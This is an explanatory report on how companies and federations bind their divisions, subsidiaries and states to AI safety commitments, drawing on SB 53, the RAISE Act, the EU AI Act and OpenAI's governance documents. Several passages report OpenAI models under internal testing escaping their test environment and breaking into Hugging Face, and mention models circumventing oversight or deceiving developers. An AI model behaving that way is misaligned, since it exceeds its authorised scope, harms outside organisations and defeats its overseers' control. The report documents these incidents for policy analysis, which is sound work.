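# Enforcing Shared AI Safety Commitments Across the Units of a Company or Federation

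## What a shared safety commitment is, and why a subunit might break it

A safety commitment is a stated undertaking to assess, limit or report risks from AI. It may be a voluntary promise, a contract term or a statutory duty. Companies and federations often adopt one commitment for all their subunits. A subunit is a part that can act on its own to some degree, such as a division or subsidiary of a company, or a state within a federation. The company or federation makes the commitment, but its subunits build and sell the models, and write or enforce the local rules. A subunit defects when it breaks the commitment while the others keep it.

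Suppose a company has promised to complete a safety review before it releases any model. Its product division has a launch date and a competitor about to ship, but the reviewers want three more weeks. The division would rather release now and let the reviewers finish afterwards. OpenAI has faced similar pressure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. But in September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its task, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds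 off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Neither episode involved a division defying its company. A closer match to that involves two separate companies. Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it runs jointly with OpenAI, under processes dating from 2021, to review frontier models before their first release. According to a New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

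In a federation, the same conflict arises when a state wants looser AI rules than the federation has set. The European Union is not fully a federation, but it makes law that binds its member states. In 2025 Hungary empowered its police to use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including people who attend a banned assembly, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Rights groups told the European Commission, the EU's executive, that this directly breaches the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which restricts real-time facial recognition in public places. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* quotes their letter, which urged the Commission to open proceedings. This is an allegation, not a court's finding, and it depends largely on whether the system counts as "real-time". Euronews (2025) described a system in which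 an algorithm searches a database for matches at the request of police.

### Divisions, subsidiaries and states

The legal form of a subunit decides who can give it orders, who can sue it and who can overrule it.

A division has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or be sued separately from the company, and in law its breach is the company's breach. Management can halt a release, replace the head of the division or cut its budget without going to court.

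A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, usually through a majority of its voting shares. It is a legal person, so it signs its own contracts, owns its own assets and owes its own debts. The parent normally exercises control by choosing the subsidiary's directors. An affiliate is, more broadly, any legal person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Two subsidiaries of one parent are therefore affiliates of each other.

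Because a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, a promise by the parent does not automatically bind the subsidiary, and the parent does not automatically pay for what the subsidiary does. The US Supreme Court addressed the parent's liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a subsidiary's operations. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, by the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, describes the two ways a parent can be liable. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separation between the two companies, normally because someone has misused it. Or the parent can be liable for its own conduct if it operated the polluting facility itself, rather than merely running the subsidiary.

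The trial court had taken a broader view, giving weight to the parent's choice of the subsidiary's board and to the fact that one of the parent's officials took charge of environmental compliance policy, as Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?* explains. *Bestfoods* concerns a single pollution statute, but its principle is part of general company law. Applied to AI, that principle gives parents an awkward incentive to stay out of their subsidiaries' safety work, because a parent that runs this work directly may take on liability that a more distant parent would escape.

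A constituent state is harder to command than either. It has its own legislature and voters, and the federation cannot dismiss its government the way a parent company can dismiss a subsidiary's directors. The federation can overrule it only where the constitution (in the EU, the treaties) grants that power. It usually does so through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. A federal rule may be a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. So a state with tougher AI rules than its federation is in breach only if the federal rule is a ceiling. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which covers events to June 2026, reports that the US federal government's stated goal is a framework able to preempt the patchwork of state laws. No such framework had been enacted by that date.

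### Frontier AI frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Leading AI developers mostly set out their safety commitments in frontier AI frameworks, which are published documents on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. The core of a typical framework is a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold, and if one reaches it, the developer must tighten security and add safeguards. Some frameworks also require the developer to stop if the safeguards fall short.

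Companies wrote the first safety frameworks on their own initiative. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight undertakings. The first five require signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will stay below them, decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the extreme case, they promise not to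 develop or deploy a model at all. The other three require them to assign internal roles and resources, be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for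 AI that runs on devices.

Google signed at Seoul, but the framework comes from Google DeepMind, its AI unit. This difference matters for holding a whole group to a commitment, because the Seoul text refers only to "organisations" and has no clause on subsidiaries or affiliates.

It also describes itself as voluntary and provides no penalty. Only eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development. All twelve include safeguards on deployment and a procedure for updating the policy, so a company can loosen its commitment without breaking it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, when it reached version 3.4.

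There is little evidence on whether the companies do what they wrote. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, assessed this in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). It rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers, and OpenAI's as in progress. It found the extent unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026, the institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the leading companies' frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth", and that some lacked clear decision authority. An impatient product division would exploit that last gap, since nobody can enforce a review if the framework does not settle who has the final say. The law has begun to make these promises binding. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework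 to meet California's SB 53, which applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

### Why a subunit defects

A subunit might break a shared safety commitment mainly because it keeps the gain and bears only part of the harm. Suppose a unit gains $40 million by skipping a safeguard, and this creates an expected harm of $100 million, such as a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The unit bears $10 million of that expected harm, and the rest falls on its sister units, its parent and the public. The unit's net gain is $30 million, although the world as a whole is $60 million worse off.

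If ten such units share all harms equally and all reason this way, each gains $40 million by skipping the safeguard but bears a tenth of each of the ten harms, $100 million in total. Each ends up $60 million worse off than if all had complied. Yet whatever the other nine do, each unit is $30 million better off skipping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why units may sincerely want a shared commitment and still break it.

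A penalty changes the calculation. If the group detects 30% of breaches, a penalty of $100 million costs a defecting unit $30 million on average, which just cancels its net gain. In general, a penalty deters when

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the breach − the unit's own share of the harm.

If detection falls to 15%, the penalty must rise to $200 million.

Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*, traces this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern form to Gary Becker in 1968. Its formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, the harm to others is $90 million, which gives a fine of $300 million, three times the figure above. The $100 million penalty deters a unit whose gain the group knows to be $40 million. The group can set the $300 million fine without knowing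 the gain, because that fine makes any unit face the full $100 million of harm, $10 million directly and $90 million in expected fines. A unit could still benefit from defecting if its gain exceeded $100 million. Economists regard defection in that case as efficient, but a body that has promised never to skip the safeguard may disagree.

Becker's best-known point is that an authority can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily. This works less well for subunits because they can lose only what they have. If a subsidiary has assets of $60 million and breaches are detected 30% of the time, its expected penalty is at most $18 million. That is less than the $30 million it gains by defecting, so it defects. The group would have to detect half of all breaches to deter it. Limited assets are also a reason to penalise subunits for skipping a safeguard, rather than only after an accident.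 If the chance of an accident is 1%, a penalty that applies only afterwards would have to be $3 billion, even if investigators traced every accident to its cause.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because clearing a guilty unit lowers the expected penalty for defecting and punishing an innocent one lowers the reward for complying. If each kind of error occurs in 10% of the cases under investigation, the necessary penalty in the example rises from $100 million to $125 million under Polinsky and Shavell's formula.

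The condition also treats the subunit as a single person who both receives the gain and pays the penalty, but these are often different people. The head of a division may collect a bonus for an early launch and leave before anyone discovers the breach. If the company fines the division, it only moves money between its own accounts unless the fine reaches somebody's pay or budget. When a federation fines a state, taxpayers pay, while the ministers who passed the offending law may have won votes with it. The condition also covers only a single decision, and units that expect to deal with one another again have further reasons to comply.

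### Override, compulsion, punishment and reputation

In an override, a higher authority replaces the subunit's decision with its own. For example, a chief executive cancels a division's release, or a federal statute preempts a state's law. An override doesn't need the subunit's cooperation, but it can come too late. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), no higher authority can recall them.

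Under compulsion, the authority orders the subunit itself to act. Hungary is an example from outside AI. In 2021 it restricted the portrayal of homosexuality to minors, and the European Commission began proceedings soon afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the law on 21 April 2026. The judgment requires Hungary to bring its legislation into line, with financial penalties possible if it does not, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). In October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to abolish the restrictions, according to Boursorama's *En Hongrie, la majorité pro-UE commence à supprimer les lois anti-LGBT+ d'Orban* (2026). The vote came more than five years after the law was adopted, and after an election had brought a pro-European majority to power, so it is unclear how far the old government would have obeyed the judgment.

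Punishment imposes a penalty for the breach but does not correct it, so the deterrence condition applies to it directly. The powers to override, compel and punish a subunit without its consent can together be called federal-style remedies. All of them require a superior with legal authority over the subunit.

A subunit that breaks the commitment can lose its reputation even if no higher authority punishes it, because customers, regulators, employees or fellow subunits who learn of the breach will trust it less. But outsiders often know a subunit by the group's name. When they do, the lost trust, like the harm from the breach, falls largely on units that kept the commitment.

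## Establishing which units are covered

Companies usually announce a safety commitment under a brand name, which can stand for several legal persons. To find out which subunits it binds, a reader has to establish five things:

1. Who made the commitment. Other companies in the group are bound only if they agree or a statute extends it to them.
2. Who trains the model. The American state laws on frontier AI place their duties on this person.
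3. Who deploys the model, that is, who makes it available to outsiders. In a large group this may be a different company from the one that trained it.
4. Who controls whom. Under the American laws, this decides whose revenue counts.
5. Which activities count. A commitment may cover public releases but leave out training, testing or use by the company's own staff.

At OpenAI, even identifying the right company is difficult. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, lists five OpenAI entities as separate defendants, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI Group PBC. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit the same month, describes OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo. If that is right, Florida has listed the same company as two defendants. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published four days before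 Florida filed, suggests otherwise, because it names OpenAI OpCo as the company responsible for complying with California's law.

### The developer under California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its duties on persons rather than groups. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it.

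Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

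Legislators narrowed this scope as the bill advanced. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to change who counts as a developer by regulation. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to enact them.

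A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The duty to comply matters most, because it turns the developer's own promises into legal obligations. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

- how it draws on national, international and industry standards;
- how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
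- what safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- when it updates the framework;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
- what internal governance ensures that all this happens;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

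California law lets each developer set the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework, whether cautious or lax, and then holds the developer to that framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

### A small laboratory in a large group

An independent laboratory with $50 million in revenue that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must produce transparency reports and incident reports, but not a framework.

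If the laboratory belongs to a group with revenue of $10 billion, the group's revenue counts, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer and must write and follow a framework. Its parent and sister companies don't have this duty unless they have trained a frontier model themselves. If the laboratory skips a test that the framework requires because its parent ordered it to, the laboratory, not the parent, has broken the duty.

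SB 53 defines an affiliate by control but does not define control, so it is unclear whether a 40% shareholder that picks half the board qualifies. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the group bought the laboratory in June, it is also unclear whether the group's revenue from the year before the purchase counts immediately.

A more serious gap exists when one company trains a model and another sells it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to "a third party", but the law does not specify whether an affiliate is one. If it isn't, a laboratory that passes its model to a sister company has not deployed it. The sister company that then sells the model to the public is not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing. Neither would have to publish a transparency report. The laboratory would still need a framework, because that duty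 does not depend on deployment. A company that only deploys models falls outside the definition of a frontier developer, although National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) prudently advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

### Two affiliates and one model

Suppose company A trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and its sister company B fine-tunes it (trains it further to adapt it) with another 0.4 × 10^26. Neither company reaches 10^26 operations alone, but together they have used 1.2 × 10^26 to train the model.

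SB 53 adds the two figures when it classifies the model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the quoted sentence does not require one company to have done both. B's version is therefore a frontier model, even though A's original is not.

It is harder to tell who owes the duties. Read literally, the definition requires a frontier developer to have used more than 10^26 operations itself. A used 0.8 × 10^26 and B used 0.4 × 10^26, so there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. The revenue rule supports this reading, because the legislature included "together with its affiliates" there but not in the compute test.

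But the definition of a frontier developer also refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. On that reading, A's 0.8 counts toward B's total, and B owes the duties because it trained the version that crossed the line. This reading fits the law's purpose better, because otherwise a group could avoid the law by splitting each training run between two subsidiaries. But it is also too broad, because a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would become a frontier developer too.

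A court might not have to choose between the readings. If A planned the whole run and B carried out the last part on A's instructions, the court could treat all 1.2 × 10^26 operations as A's. The literal reading fits the wording better, but a group that relied on it would be taking a considerable risk. It would be safer for B to comply, with A supplying the records of the original run.

### New York's RAISE Act

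New York's RAISE Act closes part of this gap. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definitions of affiliate, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. But it also defines "person", a term missing from SB 53's list of definitions, to include any "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B worked to a common plan, they would together count as one person that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and therefore as a frontier developer. The act does not settle which of them must publish the framework. A start-up that downloads A's model and fine-tunes it without A's involvement is not acting in concert with A, so the problem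 with California's law remains in that case.

New York's framework must cover the same ten subjects "in detail", while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. But New York's act has a narrower reach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act exempts accredited universities doing academic research, which SB 53 does not, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

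The act will also make it easier to identify the right company. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must file a statement giving its identity, every name it does business under, and its significant owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name every owner with a stake of 5% or more. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so the statement would normally name only a controlling owner. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

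### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Article 3 defines this as a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A parent that commissions a model from its subsidiary and sells it under the parent's brand can therefore be the provider even though it did none of the training. In California, the duties would instead fall on the subsidiary, which trained the model.

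The European definition has no revenue test and no rule on affiliates. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so both A's original and B's version would exceed it.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends first on the relationship between the companies. If the original provider modifies its model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result is still the same model and the provider does not change. An independent company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version once it uses more than a third of the original training compute. B used half as much compute as A (0.4 against 0.8), so B is the provider of the new version if it acted on its own account, while A remains responsible if B acted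 on its behalf. Either way, one of them owes the provider's duties if the model reaches the EU market. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a group could still dispute on whose behalf an affiliate was working.

OpenAI has avoided that dispute by naming a company in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and assigns oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to that company's board. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for the same models in the United States. If the American companies do the training, as seems likely, the Irish board is responsible for risks that arise largely from their work. It can meet that responsibility only if the group gives it information about those risks and the power to refuse a release.

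### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two frameworks, and the legal consequences of breaking them differ. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, is voluntary. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, so California law requires the company to comply with it.

When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document "watered-down". A comparison of the two texts supports this criticism on internal use, but not throughout.

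| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models under internal use | Includes significant agents deployed only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier | Only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
| Most dangerous capability level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express halt to development |
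| Outside evaluators | OpenAI will use them if it judges that a deployment warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Severity of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, cyber, manipulation, loss of control |

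The Frontier Governance Framework is broader in the last two rows because it applies to much smaller disasters and covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. The difference over outside evaluators is also smaller than Not For Private Gain suggests, since the older promise already depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

The newer framework's coverage of internal use looks narrow even by the standard of SB 53. The law requires a large frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework covers only that example, and only in some cases. OpenAI could reply that the law only requires it to describe its approach, whatever that is. But the omission has a practical effect, because a company cannot violate its framework on a matter the framework leaves out. SB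 53 still applies to some of what OpenAI says about its voluntary practices, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. However, it is harder to prove that a statement was false or misleading than to prove that a company skipped a required step.

The gap soon mattered, because the models whose escape OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 were under internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people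 or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer, that counts without any such harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. Its proposal would require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies prefer fewer rules.

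OpenAI's stated practice now reaches well beyond public releases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for training as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. SB 53's duty to comply would cover all of these safeguards only if OpenAI wrote them into the framework it has designated under the law.

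### Google DeepMind, xAI and changes of structure

Google's framework comes from Google DeepMind, but the February 2025 version refers to Google's models generally, and the bodies it lists for approving a response to a dangerous capability include a Google-wide council as well as Google DeepMind's own. The framework therefore seems to cover Google's frontier models in whichever product division uses them. It does not clearly bind every unit of Google in its other work, and it is even less clear that it binds the separate companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. If one of those companies trained its own frontier model without following the framework, outsiders would have little basis for saying it had broken a promise.

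SB 53 is more definite because responsibility doesn't depend on whose name is on the document's cover. If a division trained the model, the company it belongs to has the framework duty and is also responsible for a breach by any of its other divisions.

A commitment can also lose its maker. xAI signed at Seoul and published a framework in its own name. In February 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company also led by Elon Musk, acquired it. SpaceX is not among the twenty signatories, and the Seoul text has no clause on successors. What survives such a deal depends on its legal form:

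- If the acquired company continues as a subsidiary, it keeps its own promises and legal duties. The new parent's revenue counts under SB 53, but the parent has promised nothing.
- If the acquired company merges into the buyer, the buyer ordinarily takes over its contracts and legal liabilities. A voluntary commitment is neither, so there may be nothing for the law to transfer.
- If the buyer acquires only the model weights, it ordinarily takes on only the obligations it agrees to. It is not a frontier developer under SB 53 either, because it has not trained the model.

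In all three cases, SpaceX would have to adopt xAI's voluntary commitments itself before anyone could hold it to them. The statutory duties would apply regardless of what xAI promised once SpaceX itself trained a frontier model, because it would then be a frontier developer.

An internal reorganisation can make a commitment out of date in the same way. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the company's October 2025 restructuring. The framework refers to a single board, but OpenAI's nonprofit and public benefit corporation now each have their own.

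### Wording that closes the gaps

A drafter can close most of these gaps with a few sentences. The agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, extend the nonprofit's safety oversight to the corporation "and its controlled affiliates". The clauses below build on that idea and would suit a company's framework or a contract.

| Gap | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Controlled affiliates | "The Company shall comply with this Framework and shall cause every person it controls to comply. Control means holding most of the votes, or the power to appoint most of the board." |
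| Successors | "The Company shall not transfer a covered model, its weights or the business that develops it until the recipient has accepted this Framework in writing. Any company into which the Company merges shall adopt it." |
| Internal use | "This Framework applies to a covered model from the start of training, including during testing and while only the Company or its affiliates use it. Supplying a model to an affiliate counts as deployment." |
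| Fine-tuned versions | "A covered model includes every version that the Company or an affiliate makes from it by fine-tuning, distillation or other modification. Computing power used by affiliates on one model counts together." |

The fine-tuning clause mentions distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) because the smaller model may keep dangerous abilities but use too little computing power to cross a statutory threshold. The Preparedness Framework already covers distilled models, but only those with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

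The affiliates clause covers the signing company's subsidiaries, but not its parent or sister companies. If xAI had included the clause at Seoul, it would have bound xAI's subsidiaries but not SpaceX. The ultimate parent therefore has to sign, and so does any company that acquires a signatory.

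## Binding divisions and subsidiaries from the top of a company

Once a company has decided which subunits its safety commitment covers, it still has to make them keep it. The table ranks eight instruments for doing so, from weakest to strongest, by who would have to agree to end the commitment. A single executive can often waive a group policy, while dropping an undertaking to a public authority normally requires that authority's consent.

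| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How a unit can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Group policy | Senior management | Ignore it, or ask for exceptions that nobody refuses |
| Release sign-off | The reviewer or executive whose approval the policy requires | Call the release a preview, a test or a minor update |
| Budget and computing power | Whoever allocates them | Divert an allocation meant for something else, or rent capacity outside |
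| Pay and dismissal | Management or, in a subsidiary, the directors whom the parent chose | Rely on staff who leave before anyone finds out, or whom the company cannot afford to lose |
| Board committee with a veto | The committee, backed by the full board | Tell the committee too little or too late |
| Contract between parent and subsidiary | Either company, in court | Count on the parent's reluctance to sue its own subsidiary |
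| Provision in the certificate of incorporation | Shareholders, in court | Argue that a decision falls outside the provision |
| Undertaking to a public authority | The authority, in court | Report selectively, and read vague terms narrowly |

The strongest enforcement tools are also the slowest, and a lawsuit can take years. An engineer can cut off a training run's chips in minutes, and a division without chips cannot train a frontier model even if its head opposes the policy. Controlling computing power works less well against an early release, because offering a finished model to a first group of customers takes far less hardware than training it.

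Release sign-off depends on somebody submitting the model for review. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's clearance. A company can make review harder to skip by having its deployment software block any model without sign-off.

A company can use pay to deter a unit from defecting because pay affects the person who makes the decision. Suppose the head of a division earns a $2 million bonus for launching on time, and the company catches 30% of skipped reviews. Taking back the bonus costs the head $600,000 on average, so the head still gains by skipping a review to launch on time. To deter this, the company would have to take about $6.7 million from a head it catches, perhaps by cancelling unvested shares as well. It would be easier to pay the bonus only once the reviewers confirm that they have finished, because then the company doesn't have to catch anyone.

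The threat of dismissal works only if the company can do without the person. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was reinstated within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not have kept the company running without its staff.

A parent company can bind only its subsidiaries by contract, since a division cannot sign one. The contract outlasts a change of managers and can survive the sale of the subsidiary. But the parent and the subsidiary can amend it whenever they both agree, and the parent usually chooses the people who act for both. The contract is therefore much stronger if an outsider has to see or approve the amendments.

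### Why antitrust law permits safety agreements within a group

If two rival developers agreed to delay their models until both had passed a safety test, they could face a claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute against agreements that restrain trade. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can make the same agreement without that risk, because the US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) that section 1 does not cover agreements between them.

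Copperweld had bought Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal executive set up a competing business, Copperweld wrote to potential suppliers and customers to discourage them from dealing with it. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, but the Supreme Court reversed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between separate economic actors, and the Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have a complete unity of interest. Coordination between a company and its own division is not a conspiracy, and the Court saw no reason to treat a unit differently because the company had chosen to incorporate it.

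A group can require all its wholly owned subsidiaries to share test results, delay a release or withhold a dangerous capability from sale without violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. A group with monopoly power can still violate section 2, which applies to a single firm's conduct.

*Copperweld* also did not decide how antitrust law treats a parent that owns only part of its subsidiary. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company it controls, so it cannot simply rely on the decision. Its safety agreement with the company still seems to carry little antitrust risk, because the nonprofit does not compete with the company in selling AI models.

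### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

OpenAI uses the strongest instruments in the table, and some of the documents are public. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 it proposed to remove the business from the nonprofit's oversight, but changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

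The California Attorney General's Office (2025) and the nonprofit agreed to the terms in a memorandum of understanding. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection on similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them.

**Power over directors.** The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can other shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

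If the Foundation opposed the removal, the other shareholders would need to be nearly unanimous to carry it. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. If each share carried one vote, removal would need the support of about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation does not hold, which the others could not reach without Microsoft.

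The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, sell material assets or weaken the Class N rights. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

**The mission-only rule.** Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against purpose. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation says the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to skip a safeguard to beat a competitor to market would break this rule, even if the decision made the company more valuable.

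The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. Halting a dangerous release plainly qualifies. Cutting the safety team's budget probably does too, but a director could call it a financial matter and weigh profit again. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as those about lobbying.

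The rule also depends on what the mission is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax filing cannot amend. Delaware's description of that mission includes the safe development and distribution of the technology.

Investors have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to disregard investors' financial interests, so in practice enforcement falls to the Foundation and the attorneys general. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

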